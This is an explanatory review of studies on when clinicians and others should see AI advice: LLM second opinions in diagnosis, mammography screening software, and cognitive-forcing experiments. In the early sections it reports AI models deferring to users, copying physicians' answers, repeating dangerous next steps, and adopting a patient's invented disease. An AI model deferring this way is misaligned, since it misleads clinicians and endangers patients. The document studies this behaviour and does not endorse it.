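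Suppose a physician answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and an AI answers 80% correctly, with unrelated errors. When they agree, they are right 90% of the time (0.56 ÷ 0.62). Now suppose the AI copies the physician's answer half the time and otherwise answers as before. Its accuracy falls only to 75%, but when the two agree, they are right just 78% of the time (0.63 ÷ 0.81). A physician who takes agreement as confirmation will therefore be too confident. The AI also correctly answers only 40% of the questions the physician got wrong, down from 80%. Testing the AI without showing it the physician's answers would not reveal these problems, because it would have nothing to copy.

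How much harm the copying does depends on the physician and the model. When Lopez and colleagues attached an expert's list that contained the correct diagnosis, all 21 combinations included that diagnosis more often, by 20 percentage points on average, though a model could achieve this by repeating the list. When the attached list lacked the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5 points less often on average. The drop was 30 points for GPT-4o but almost zero for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. For GPT-5, it was 10 points when the model answered immediately and 2 to 4 points when it was set to reason longer first, but more reasoning made no consistent difference for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

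The misleading lists also included next steps that could hurt a patient. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that expert physicians had rated as potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11%. In the three models tested, telling the model that the clinician was uncertain restored the lost accuracy and kept the benefit of expert input. The GPT-4 in the trial was older than most of these models, so it may have been more easily swayed than a current system when giving second opinions.

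Patients can influence an AI in the same way. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) describes a simulated consultation in which Google's Gemma-3-27B initially ranked the correct diagnosis first. The simulated patient then expressed a belief in "Vorliera syndrome", a disease the researchers had made up, and within one turn the model ranked that disease first.

A more reliable remedy than a better instruction is to have the software generate the AI's analysis from the case alone, store it, and show it after the physician has answered. The physician would still see the analysis second, but the physician's answer could not influence it. Only the synthesis needs both sets of answers.

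### Better results from late advice

Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about order in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*. Physicians made diagnoses in one of three conditions: with AI advice shown alongside the clinical information, with AI advice shown after an initial diagnosis, or with no AI advice. Diagnoses were most accurate when the advice came after an initial diagnosis and least accurate without advice. Calibration, or how well people's confidence matches their accuracy, followed the same order. These rankings don't show whether the gain from delaying the advice is worth the extra time. Yin, Ngiam and Teo (2020) had announced a plan to test the timing of AI advice on physicians in *Work Design in Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Applications*.

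Physicians also thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers' analysis of what they said suggests why waiting helped. Those who saw the advice later processed the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more actively with the AI's reasons. They were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice than physicians who saw it at the start, and they benefited more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis.

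That last result counts against the prediction that committing to an answer makes people cling to it. Physicians seem to have gained from correct advice without becoming more vulnerable to wrong advice.

The think-aloud method can also reveal an early leaning in people who never write one down, but having to explain themselves may make physicians think more carefully than they would on a busy ward. The recordings make it plausible that more thorough thinking led to the better diagnoses, but they don't prove it. Yin and colleagues varied when physicians saw the advice but did not separately vary how hard they thought, so something else about the later advice might have led to both.

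### Late advice as a challenge to experts

In a smaller experiment, the better order depended on the difficulty of the case. *The Devil's Advocate* reports on 30 experienced physiatrists (rehabilitation physicians) who diagnosed swallowing disorders from video. In this crossover experiment, each physician used both workflows. This avoids comparing groups with different skills, though habits from the first workflow can carry over into the second.

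Seeing the AI's advice after an unaided decision led physicians to reflect and improved their performance on cases of medium difficulty, but it could make performance worse on difficult cases. The researchers attribute this to a threat to professional identity. When advice arrives after a decision, physicians can compare the two directly, and a contradiction is hard to overlook. Senior experts, whose standing rests on their independent judgment, may then resist the advice. Showing the advice alongside the video reduced this resistance, but on simpler cases it risked automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

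A physician who rejects the AI's advice keeps their first diagnosis, so resistance alone can't make them less accurate than they were unaided. They only lose the benefit of the advice, unless some physicians change their answers to move further from the AI's. The harm on difficult cases is therefore most naturally read as lower accuracy than when advice is shown from the start. Wounded pride is only one possible cause of the resistance. On a hard case, an expert may have spent longer building an argument for one diagnosis, and may keep it because the reasons still seem good. In Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's calorie experiment, people discounted advice even though nobody's professional standing was at stake.

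The idea fits the veterinary radiologists, but it fits Everett and colleagues' physicians less well. Nearly half of the AI-second group were attendings, who have finished their specialist training, yet the group as a whole readily revised its answers. This is a guess, but a table that credits each diagnosis to the physician, the AI or both may feel less like a challenge than a bare contradiction does.

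### What could explain the disagreement

The two larger experiments conflict less than they appear to. Everett and colleagues' overall scores are compatible with a small advantage for consulting the AI second. Only the 8.9-point difference on the final diagnosis and next steps clearly favors consulting it first, and the lower limit of that difference is about one point. Chance may explain much of the disagreement. If it doesn't, several differences in design could be responsible, though no experiment has directly tested any of these explanations.

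The most obvious possible explanation is that the AI copied the physicians' answers. Waiting to show the AI's analysis should help most when the analysis includes something the physician hadn't thought of. But in Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI shown second had already received the physician's answers and moved its list towards them, so the AI-second physicians may have received worse advice than the AI-first physicians did. A system that works only from the patient's data wouldn't have this problem. The AI-based diagnostic algorithm in Yin and colleagues' 2020 plan may have worked this way.

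The quality of the advice could matter too, as it did for the invented designs A and B. GPT-4 outscored unaided physicians by 12 points in the trial, which favours an order that makes people follow the AI more readily. Everett and colleagues suspect that the AI's suggestions are more persuasive when they come first. Yin and colleagues tested whether physicians could tell correct advice from incorrect advice, which requires a reasonable amount of incorrect advice. The more of it there was in their experiment, the greater the advantage would have been for the order that made physicians better at telling the two apart.

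The trial also differed in what it asked physicians to produce, which was lists with supporting arguments, and graders gave credit for anything plausible. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first could build their answer from it, while those who saw it after finishing a full answer had to rewrite what they had. Late advice would then lead to lower scores because editing takes effort, even if physicians anchored on neither the AI's analysis nor their own first answer.

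Engagement with the AI may explain more than order does. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, physicians who received late advice engaged more with the AI's reasoning. In Everett and colleagues' trial, 89% of AI-first physicians wrote to the AI beyond what the task required, compared with 67% of AI-second physicians. These measures differ, and physicians who send more messages aren't necessarily thinking harder, but in both experiments the order that produced more engagement also produced better diagnoses. AI-second physicians in the trial may have had less reason to ask questions because the synthesis appeared automatically, or they may have been short of time after working through the case once.

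Adding a third group to Everett and colleagues' design could separate most of these explanations. Physicians in this group would answer first and then see an analysis that the AI had produced from the case alone. If they did better than the existing AI-second group, copying was part of the problem. If they still did worse than the AI-first group, the cause would have to lie with the physicians or the task. The experiment would also need enough cases on which the AI is wrong, with the results for those cases reported separately.

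## Mammography screening: AI prompts after the radiologist's own reading

In breast screening, radiologists check large numbers of mammograms (breast X-rays). The service recalls women with suspicious scans for further tests, such as ultrasound or a biopsy. Screening detects cancer in only about six in every thousand women, so its signs are easy to overlook. Services have used software prompts to catch such oversights for more than 25 years, and the question of when radiologists should see the prompts has existed for just as long.

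### The second-reader rule

In June 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection (CAD) system that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The approval order required radiologists to complete an initial reading before seeing the marks. This two-step workflow is called "second-reader" mode. In the later "concurrent" mode, a one-step workflow, radiologists see the marks while they read.

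An FDA advisory panel recommended that manufacturers test mammography CAD in both concurrent and sequential modes, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA Panel Backs Testing Of Concurrent And Sequential Mammography CAD* (2008). The agency's current guidance, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), still lists timing among the factors that may affect users' performance with such software, along with the number and appearance of its marks.

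By the time the panel met, there was evidence that CAD did little good in ordinary use. Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007) studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 US sites, seven of which adopted CAD during the study. After adoption, specificity (the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly clear) fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, according to NEJM Clinician, so false alarms rose from 98 to 128 per 1,000 women without cancer. Biopsies rose by 19.7%, but the cancer detection rate did not change, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy*.

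*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) compared 495,818 readings with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 129,807 without it. It found no difference in specificity or in sensitivity, the share of cancers that radiologists detect. However, radiologists found more ductal carcinoma in situ with CAD, according to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography*. This is an early form of cancer that may never become dangerous.

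Some results were more favourable. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a 2008 study in which CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls. In a British trial of 31,057 women, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), one radiologist with CAD detected about as many cancers as two radiologists without it. The rates were 7.02 and 7.06 per 1,000 women, but the single reader with CAD recalled 3.9% of women and the two readers only 3.4%, according to *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*

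None of these studies compared second-reader with concurrent mode, so the disappointing results don't show that the rule was a mistake. False marks are a more likely cause. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without CAD. The software put false marks on 73 of the 89 cases without cancer and marked the cancer in only 16 of the other 31. With CAD, radiologists identified 42% of cancers instead of 32%, but they also recalled 24% of the women without cancer instead of 17%. Radiologists who see that many false marks must either follow some of them and recall healthy women, or get used to dismissing marks and risk dismissing true ones too.

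Lehman and colleagues also found that radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without it had lower sensitivity with it (England and Jiang, 2015, *Computer-aided detection not associated with improved accuracy in digital screening mammography*). This result is harder to explain, because if radiologists keep every suspicion from their first reading, later marks can only add to the cancers they find. They may have searched less carefully because they expected the software to catch what they missed, or they may have dropped a suspicion when no mark appeared beside it. The two sets of mammograms may also have differed, since nobody assigned them at random. If radiologists did search less carefully, a two-step workflow doesn't fully protect the first reading from the computer's influence, because they know the second step is coming.

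### A "normal" tag before the reading and an alert after it

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a newer product that combines early and late advice. Their PRAIM study covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. In the German programme, two radiologists read every scan independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman.

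The software, Vara MG, tagged 57% of scans as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist, where they could see the tag before opening the images. It rated another 1.5% as highly suspicious but did not show that verdict at first. If a radiologist judged one of these scans normal, an alert called the "safety net" appeared and showed the suspicious region, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the suggestion. The alert therefore appeared only when the radiologist and the software disagreed, a design that face-matching experiments have also tested. The remaining scans, about four in ten, had neither a tag nor an alert.

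In the AI group, at least one of the two radiologists used the software. The alerts there had the following results:

| Stage | Scans | Share of previous row |
|---|---|---|
| All scans in the AI group | 260,739 | |
| AI rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Radiologist judged it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| Service recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
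| Tests confirmed cancer | 204 | 38% |

Alerts appeared only when the AI disagreed with the radiologist, so the 48% acceptance rate is a switch rate. It is far higher than the 5% among the veterinary radiologists, who also saw the AI's findings after a first reading. Several differences could explain this. The German radiologists saw an alert on fewer than one scan in a hundred and had to respond to it, whereas the veterinary radiologists saw 33 percentages on every X-ray and could leave their completed form unchanged. The German scans also belonged to real patients. And accepting an alert was a small step, because it sent the scan to a consensus conference and did not by itself recall anyone.

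People may accept a late prompt because it makes them look again or because they defer to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had changed their ratings after seeing an AI's output. Some said the AI had highlighted a finding they had overlooked, and others said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

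About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, and the 204 cancers made up 12% of all those found in the AI group. Some of them might have been found without the software, although Eisemann and colleagues state that they would have been missed. For 59% of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the software, and the other might have sent the scan to a conference without any prompt. Radiologists who rely on the safety net may also read less carefully, in which case some alerts would be for cancers that the same person would have noticed without the software. It will take two to three years of follow-up to establish how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, and until then it isn't possible to tell how well radiologists distinguished good alerts from bad ones.

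### What the German comparison can show

Screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were nearly equal, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, and the 7.8% increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance.

These figures are adjusted. The raw detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the raw recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 against 38.4). The researchers adjusted the rates because radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the AI software. Some read the scans tagged "normal" with it and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI software at first lacked a convenient zoom. This left the group without AI with a larger share of suspicious scans. To correct for this,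 the researchers gave the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on which radiologists read them and whether the AI had rated them normal. In a check where the method should have found no effect, it found one of 0.8%, but the confidence interval reached 11.6%, so some bias could remain. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

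Even with perfect adjustment, PRAIM could only compare the whole AI package with no AI. Eisemann and colleagues argue that holding back the alert until after the radiologist's own reading limits automation bias. This is plausible, but PRAIM could not test it because it had no group of radiologists who saw the same alerts before reading.

The study's counts allow a rough check on the early "normal" tag, because the AI also rated the scans in the group without AI support. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans that the AI had rated normal. Those in the other group found 25 among 107,164, and at that rate the AI group would have found about 36. The tag may therefore have led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, which would fit with an early verdict anchoring people. However, a gap this small could be due to chance, and the counts are unadjusted. Radiologists in the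 AI group also recalled slightly more of the women whose scans the AI had rated normal (1.2% against 1.1%), which doesn't suggest that they were clearing these scans with little scrutiny. They spent a median of 16 seconds on scans with the tag and 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor an alert, but normal scans may be quicker to read anyway.

### Risk scores first, marks last

The Swedish MASAI trial deliberately used early AI output to influence radiologists. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, which radiologists could see from the start. Two radiologists read the 7% of scans that scored 10, and one radiologist read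 nearly all the others. The software also marked suspicious regions on scans that scored 8 or more, but these marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading.

The researchers wanted the early score to create a "beneficial bias". In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported that radiologists found cancer in one in 14 scans scored 10, but in only about one in 5,000 scored 1 to 7. A radiologist who knows the score can reasonably recall a woman with a high score on weaker signs, and require stronger signs when the score is low. Collins made a similar point about anchoring, that being influenced by an accurate AI isn't necessarily an error.

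| | PRAIM | MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| Shown before the reading | "Normal" tag on more than half of scans | Risk score on nearly all scans |
| Shown after the reading | Alert and location, only if the radiologist missed a highly suspicious scan | Marks on suspicious regions, for scores of 8 to 10 |
| Radiologists per scan with AI | Two | One for most scans, two for a score of 10 |
| Assignment to groups | Radiologists' choice | Random |
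| Cancers detected per 1,000, with and without AI | 6.7 and 5.7 | 6.4 and 5.0 |
| Women recalled, with and without AI | 3.7% and 3.8% | 2.1% and 1.9% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000, with and without AI | Not reported | 1.55 and 1.76 |

Hernström and colleagues found that the share of false alarms was about the same with AI (1.5%) as without it (1.4%), although the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Radiologists were told to recall women with the very highest AI scores (about 1.2% of scans) unless the AI's finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 39% of these women.

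If a low score made radiologists overlook cancers, many of these would later appear as interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found slightly fewer interval cancers with AI. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, and its confidence interval, 0.65 to 1.18, excluded the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit. The trial was too small to show that AI reduces interval cancers (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026), but showing scores early did not noticeably increase them.

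Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret because sensitivity counts every cancer detected at screening as a success. AI-supported screening detected 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, calculated from the rates. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so the other 65 or so extra detections may be partly due to chance, and partly cancers that standard screening would have found in a later round or that would never have caused harm.

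MASAI is much stronger evidence than PRAIM that AI-supported screening can work. Like PRAIM, though, it doesn't isolate the effect of showing the AI's marks after the radiologist's own reading, because no group saw the marks before reading and no group had the marks without the early score. It also covered only one round of screening, and radiologists interviewed by Diagnostic Imaging (2026) questioned whether its results would carry over to the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each scan.

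### Wrong ratings from a supposed AI

An earlier experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), showed that early advice can badly mislead radiologists. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings. Each mammogram came with a rating presented as an AI's, but the researchers controlled which ratings were wrong. The first ten were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

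| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the AI's rating was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow wrong ratings that made a finding look more serious than it was.

These gaps probably overstate the harm. Radiologists working alone would have misjudged some of the 12 mammograms anyway, and the experiment had no unaided group to measure how many. Ten correct ratings in a row also gave participants a reason to trust the system. No group made a first decision before seeing the ratings, so the experiment can't show whether a delay would have helped. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggests displaying the AI's confidence, teaching users how the system reaches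 its ratings and making them feel accountable, but none of these safeguards changes when the rating appears.

MASAI's results are compatible with this experiment. Dratsch and colleagues measured accuracy on cases where the AI was wrong (w in the earlier formula), while MASAI measured overall performance with an AI whose scores were seldom badly misleading. Low accuracy on misleading cases has little effect on overall performance when those cases are rare. The kind of advice may also matter. Radiologists can easily copy a BI-RADS category because it is the assessment they have to give, but after seeing a risk score of 10 they still have to find something on the scan that justifies a recall.

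### Gains from the AI and gains from the workflow

Radiologists saw both ImageChecker's marks and PRAIM's alerts after their own reading, so order can't explain why the results were so much better in PRAIM. The main difference is probably the number of false alarms. CAD marked 82% of the cancer-free cases in the test with 19 radiologists, while PRAIM's AI rated only 1.5% of all scans as highly suspicious. That figure is low partly because the developers tuned the alert to avoid false alarms, but a less accurate AI tuned the same way would have caught fewer cancers.

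The "normal" tags are also useful largely because the AI is accurate. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans with this tag, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. So nearly all of the gain in detection came from the other scans, and radiologists' readings of the tagged scans led to many recalls but few diagnoses.

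In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists read scans without seeing the AI's output. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a high AI score sent a scan to the consensus conference even if no radiologist had found it suspicious. According to Eisemann and colleagues, one radiologist plus the AI detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. The AI can't have influenced the initial readings, so this gain must come from its accuracy and the way the service combined the results. MASAI's gain was much larger, at 29%, which Hernström and colleagues suggest may be because radiologists saw the AI's output while reading, or because the software was different.

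An AI that finds more cancers than a radiologist can also raise more false alarms. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an AI working alone detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, but it would have recalled 6.5% of women instead of 5.5%. The workflows in PRAIM and MASAI let people filter out false alarms. In PRAIM, German radiologists rejected just over half of the alerts, and consensus conferences dismissed half of the rest. In MASAI, radiologists cleared 61% of the scans with the very highest AI scores, even though they saw the scores before reading the scans.

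## Choosing ingredients for a meal: delaying the AI's advice to make people think

The effect of timing is easier to isolate in online experiments with simple tasks than in breast-screening studies. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked people to make meals lower in carbohydrate, usually with help from an AI that was wrong on a quarter of the meals. The experiment is often cited to support the recommendation that people decide before they see an AI's verdict. Delaying the advice, or making people ask for it, led them to follow fewer wrong suggestions but did not make their decisions more accurate overall.

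### A general rule about the AI

Buçinca and colleagues doubted that people read each explanation an AI gives, notice faulty reasoning and reject the verdict, as designers often hope when they add explanations. They drew on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking ("System 1") from slow, deliberate thinking ("System 2"). Checking an explanation takes deliberate effort, which people tend to avoid. The researchers proposed that people instead form a general rule about how far to trust the AI and apply it to every case. An explanation may then raise trust whatever it contains, because people take its presence as a sign of competence. Buçinca's later dissertation, *Worker-Centric AI for Decision Support*, adds that ready-made decisions and explanations make the problem worse, because people can adopt them with little effort.

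If this theory is right, better explanations won't help much, and designers need to interrupt the habit at the moment of decision. Medicine does this with "cognitive forcing functions", such as checklists, diagnostic time-outs and requirements to give a reason for ruling out another diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice. They predicted that people would do better when the AI was wrong, and therefore better overall, but that people would like the designs less.

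### The meals and the six designs

Participants saw a photograph of a meal and made two choices, each from a separate list of about ten ingredients. They first picked the ingredient on the plate with the most carbohydrate, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A random guesser would get the first choice right 10% of the time and both right 1% of the time. The best replacement was the one with the highest score on a formula that combined the reduction in carbohydrate with the proportion of flavour molecules the two ingredients share. Hardly anyone could work that out unaided, so the first choice is the fairer test of a person's judgment.

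The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing an ingredient that contained little carbohydrate. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and four possible replacements, with the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. Participants could therefore catch a mistake by noticing that an ingredient on the plate, such as rice, was missing from the list of recognised ingredients.

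| Design | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| No AI | Only the meal and the two lists |
| Explanation | The AI's suggestion and explanation at once |
| Uncertainty | The same, plus the AI's confidence when it was unsure |
| Update | The meal alone for a first decision, then the suggestion and explanation, with a chance to revise |
| Wait | A message that the AI was processing the image, then the suggestion and explanation after 30 seconds |
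| On demand | The suggestion and explanation only after clicking a button |

The explanation and uncertainty designs are ordinary one-step workflows. Update, wait and on demand are the forcing designs, and update is also a two-step workflow. Each participant used two designs and was scored on 12 meals with each. The AI was wrong on three of every 12. Every design with AI included an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations themselves helped.

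### Better answers when the AI was wrong, but not overall

The main analysis of the 199 participants pooled the two ordinary displays and the three forcing designs:

| | No AI | Ordinary displays | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main carbohydrate source, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Made both choices correctly, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
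| Made both correctly when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

(For people without AI, the rows about wrong advice cover the same meals.)

When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs found the main source more than three times as often as people using the ordinary displays. They chose the AI's wrong ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for the ordinary displays. But people working without the AI found the main source on 49% of these meals, so wrong advice still made people much less accurate. When the researchers counted both choices together, the share of wrong suggestions that people followed fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

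Across all meals, accuracy did not measurably differ between the forcing designs and the ordinary displays. Both groups did better than people without AI but fell well short of the AI's own 75%. Using T = a·c + (1 − a)·w, the averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the main source about 72% of the time with the ordinary displays and 67% with forcing. Forcing gained 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong and lost about 5 on the rest, which nearly cancels out. At these rates, forcing improves the first choice only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. For both choices together, the threshold is about 56%.

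Decisions improved only on the meals where the AI was wrong, a detail that later descriptions of the experiment can omit. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns AI-assisted writing, summarises the finding as better objective decisions but worse usability.

### Reading the explanations or following less

People may have improved on those meals because they examined the explanations, as the theory predicts, or only because the AI influenced them less. If forcing had made half of the participants ignore the AI, while the other half used it as they would an ordinary display, the group would have found the main source on about 29% of the meals where the AI was wrong, close to the actual 27%. But the group would have found it on only 49% of all meals, below the actual 57%. So people using the forcing designs seem to have been selective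 about when to follow the AI.

They could have done that without reading any explanations. Someone who recognises rice as the main source can keep that answer and consult the AI only about unfamiliar dishes. In the on-demand design, that person might never see the wrong advice about the rice. Buçinca and colleagues don't report how often people asked for the AI's advice.

Pooling the three forcing designs also weakens the case for asking people to decide first. The researchers found no significant differences among the designs, but judging by the number of decisions they analysed, only about 44 people used each one, too few to detect a modest difference. A 30-second wait may have worked as well as deciding first. Later studies of whether lay users should decide before or after seeing advice did not find the same benefit, and face-matching experiments have tested advice on request separately.

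The exclusions may have favoured forcing too. The researchers removed 49 of their 260 recruits for choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate more than 55% of the time. Careless participants who copied the AI would pass this check, because the AI suggested ingredients that were on the plate, but those who clicked at random without looking at the advice might fail it. The ordinary displays may therefore have kept more of the careless participants, whose copying counted as overreliance.

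### Lower ratings and the enjoyment of thinking

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary displays (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less inclined to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but these two differences could be due to chance. They found the task equally difficult with both.

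The paper's conclusion that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most therefore depends largely on correlations. People who trusted or liked the system less did better when the AI was wrong, and so did people who found the task harder. The designs may partly explain these correlations. But someone who catches an AI making mistakes has good reason to trust it less, and someone who distrusts it from the start is less likely to follow its mistakes. Low trust might therefore accompany good decisions in any design, and forcing doesn't necessarily cause it.

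Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thought. They gave participants four questions about it and split them at the median:

| When the AI was wrong | Ordinary displays | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| High need for cognition, both choices correct | 2% | 11% |
| Low need for cognition, both choices correct | 3% | 6% |
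| High need for cognition, found the main source | 8% | 29% |
| Low need for cognition, found the main source | 9% | 26% |

For the full answer, only the improvement from 2% to 11% was statistically significant. The researchers warn that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups, but the evidence for this is weak. Both groups became much better at finding the main source, by 21 and 17 points, so they seem to have benefited almost equally in spotting the AI's mistake. The larger benefit for people who enjoy thinking appears mainly when the replacement is counted too. The researchers also analysed the groups separately, and a significant result in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ.

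With the ordinary displays, people who enjoy thinking chose the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. This fits the theory poorly, because we would expect the reverse if overreliance came only from a reluctance to think. The others made more mistakes of their own, so they may have paid less attention to both the AI and the meal. People who enjoy thinking also reported less trust in the forcing designs and less wish to use them, while the other group's ratings hardly changed.

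### Predicting outcomes for defendants and borrowers

Two earlier experiments more directly test the effect of making a first decision. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked online workers to estimate risks from short profiles of real people. In one experiment, 1,156 participants estimated how likely defendants were to be arrested again or miss court if released before trial. In the other, 732 participants estimated how likely borrowers were to default on a loan. Each participant judged 40 profiles on a scale from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10.

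The advice came from statistical models the researchers trained on past cases. Among other conditions, some participants worked alone, some saw the model's estimate with the profile, and some made a first estimate before seeing the model's and then estimated again. Each estimate scored 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect estimate scores 1, and an estimate of 50% always scores 0.75.

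| Average score | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| One-step workflow | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Two-step workflow, first estimates | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Two-step workflow, final estimates | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

In both experiments, the two-step workflow had the best score of all the conditions that involved a person. For defendants, it closed 60% of the gap between unaided people and the model, compared with 46% for the one-step workflow. For borrowers, the figures were 82% and 68%. The two-step workflow's advantage was statistically significant in both experiments (p = 0.041 and p = 0.019), but tiny compared with the variation between individual estimates.

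Participants' first estimates, made before they saw the model's estimate for that profile, already showed most of the improvement over unaided people. Green and Chen conclude that the model's estimates on earlier profiles had trained people to judge later ones. First estimates for defendants improved over the session, and those for borrowers improved sharply after the first profile. Making an estimate and then seeing the model's answer may work like a practice question with feedback.

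Participants may have learned roughly how common the bad outcomes were without getting better at telling one defendant from another. A few glimpses of the model's estimates could have taught them this. In the researchers' samples, 32% of defendants and 26% of borrowers had the bad outcome. Anyone who answered 30% for every profile would have scored 0.781 for defendants and 0.806 for borrowers, close to the best scores people achieved with the model. Unaided participants did little better than someone who always answered 50%.

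This learning makes first answers a less reliable measure of how people perform without an AI. Experts probably have less to learn from seeing a few of an AI's answers, but such learning may also have improved the veterinary radiologists' first readings and the first diagnoses in Everett and colleagues' trial.

The results on reliance also differ from those for the meals. Across Green and Chen's conditions, average scores were higher where people matched the model's estimate more often, so the two-step workflow doesn't seem to have succeeded by making people more sceptical of the model. Making a first estimate also didn't help people judge when to rely on the model, as their reliance was unrelated to how good its estimate was for a particular profile.

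The two-step workflow did reduce one racial disparity. In the one-step workflow, participants' departures from the model's estimates were on average 2.3 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. In the two-step workflow, the gap was 0.6 points. The racial gap in how strongly the model pulled estimates upwards was also much smaller in the two-step workflow. That comparison is less reliable, because the researchers calculated the model's influence from each person's own first estimate in the two-step workflow but from other people's average in the one-step workflow.

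### Leaving out part of the explanation

Designers can also try to make people think by withholding part of the explanation instead of delaying the advice. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this in two experiments with online participants. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network in which each link had a length. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received an AI's suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

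A partial explanation is meant to give people a start and leave them to finish the reasoning. In an invented example, a partial explanation for a route might add up the first few links and let the person add the rest. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it further.

Buçinca and colleagues compared forcing with displays that already gave a full explanation. By that standard, partial explanations failed, because people did better with full ones. The result also counts against a strong form of the theory, in which people ignore the content of explanations unless something forces them to think. Nothing forced participants with full explanations to think, yet they caught more of the AI's mistakes than those who had to fill in the gaps.

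A likely reason is that a full explanation made checking easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. Adding up a route that is laid out in full takes little effort, and a wrong total is easy to spot. In the meal task, the mistake was an ingredient missing from the list, but the explanation's detailed figures were about the replacements, so more detail about flavour would not have helped anyone notice the mistake.

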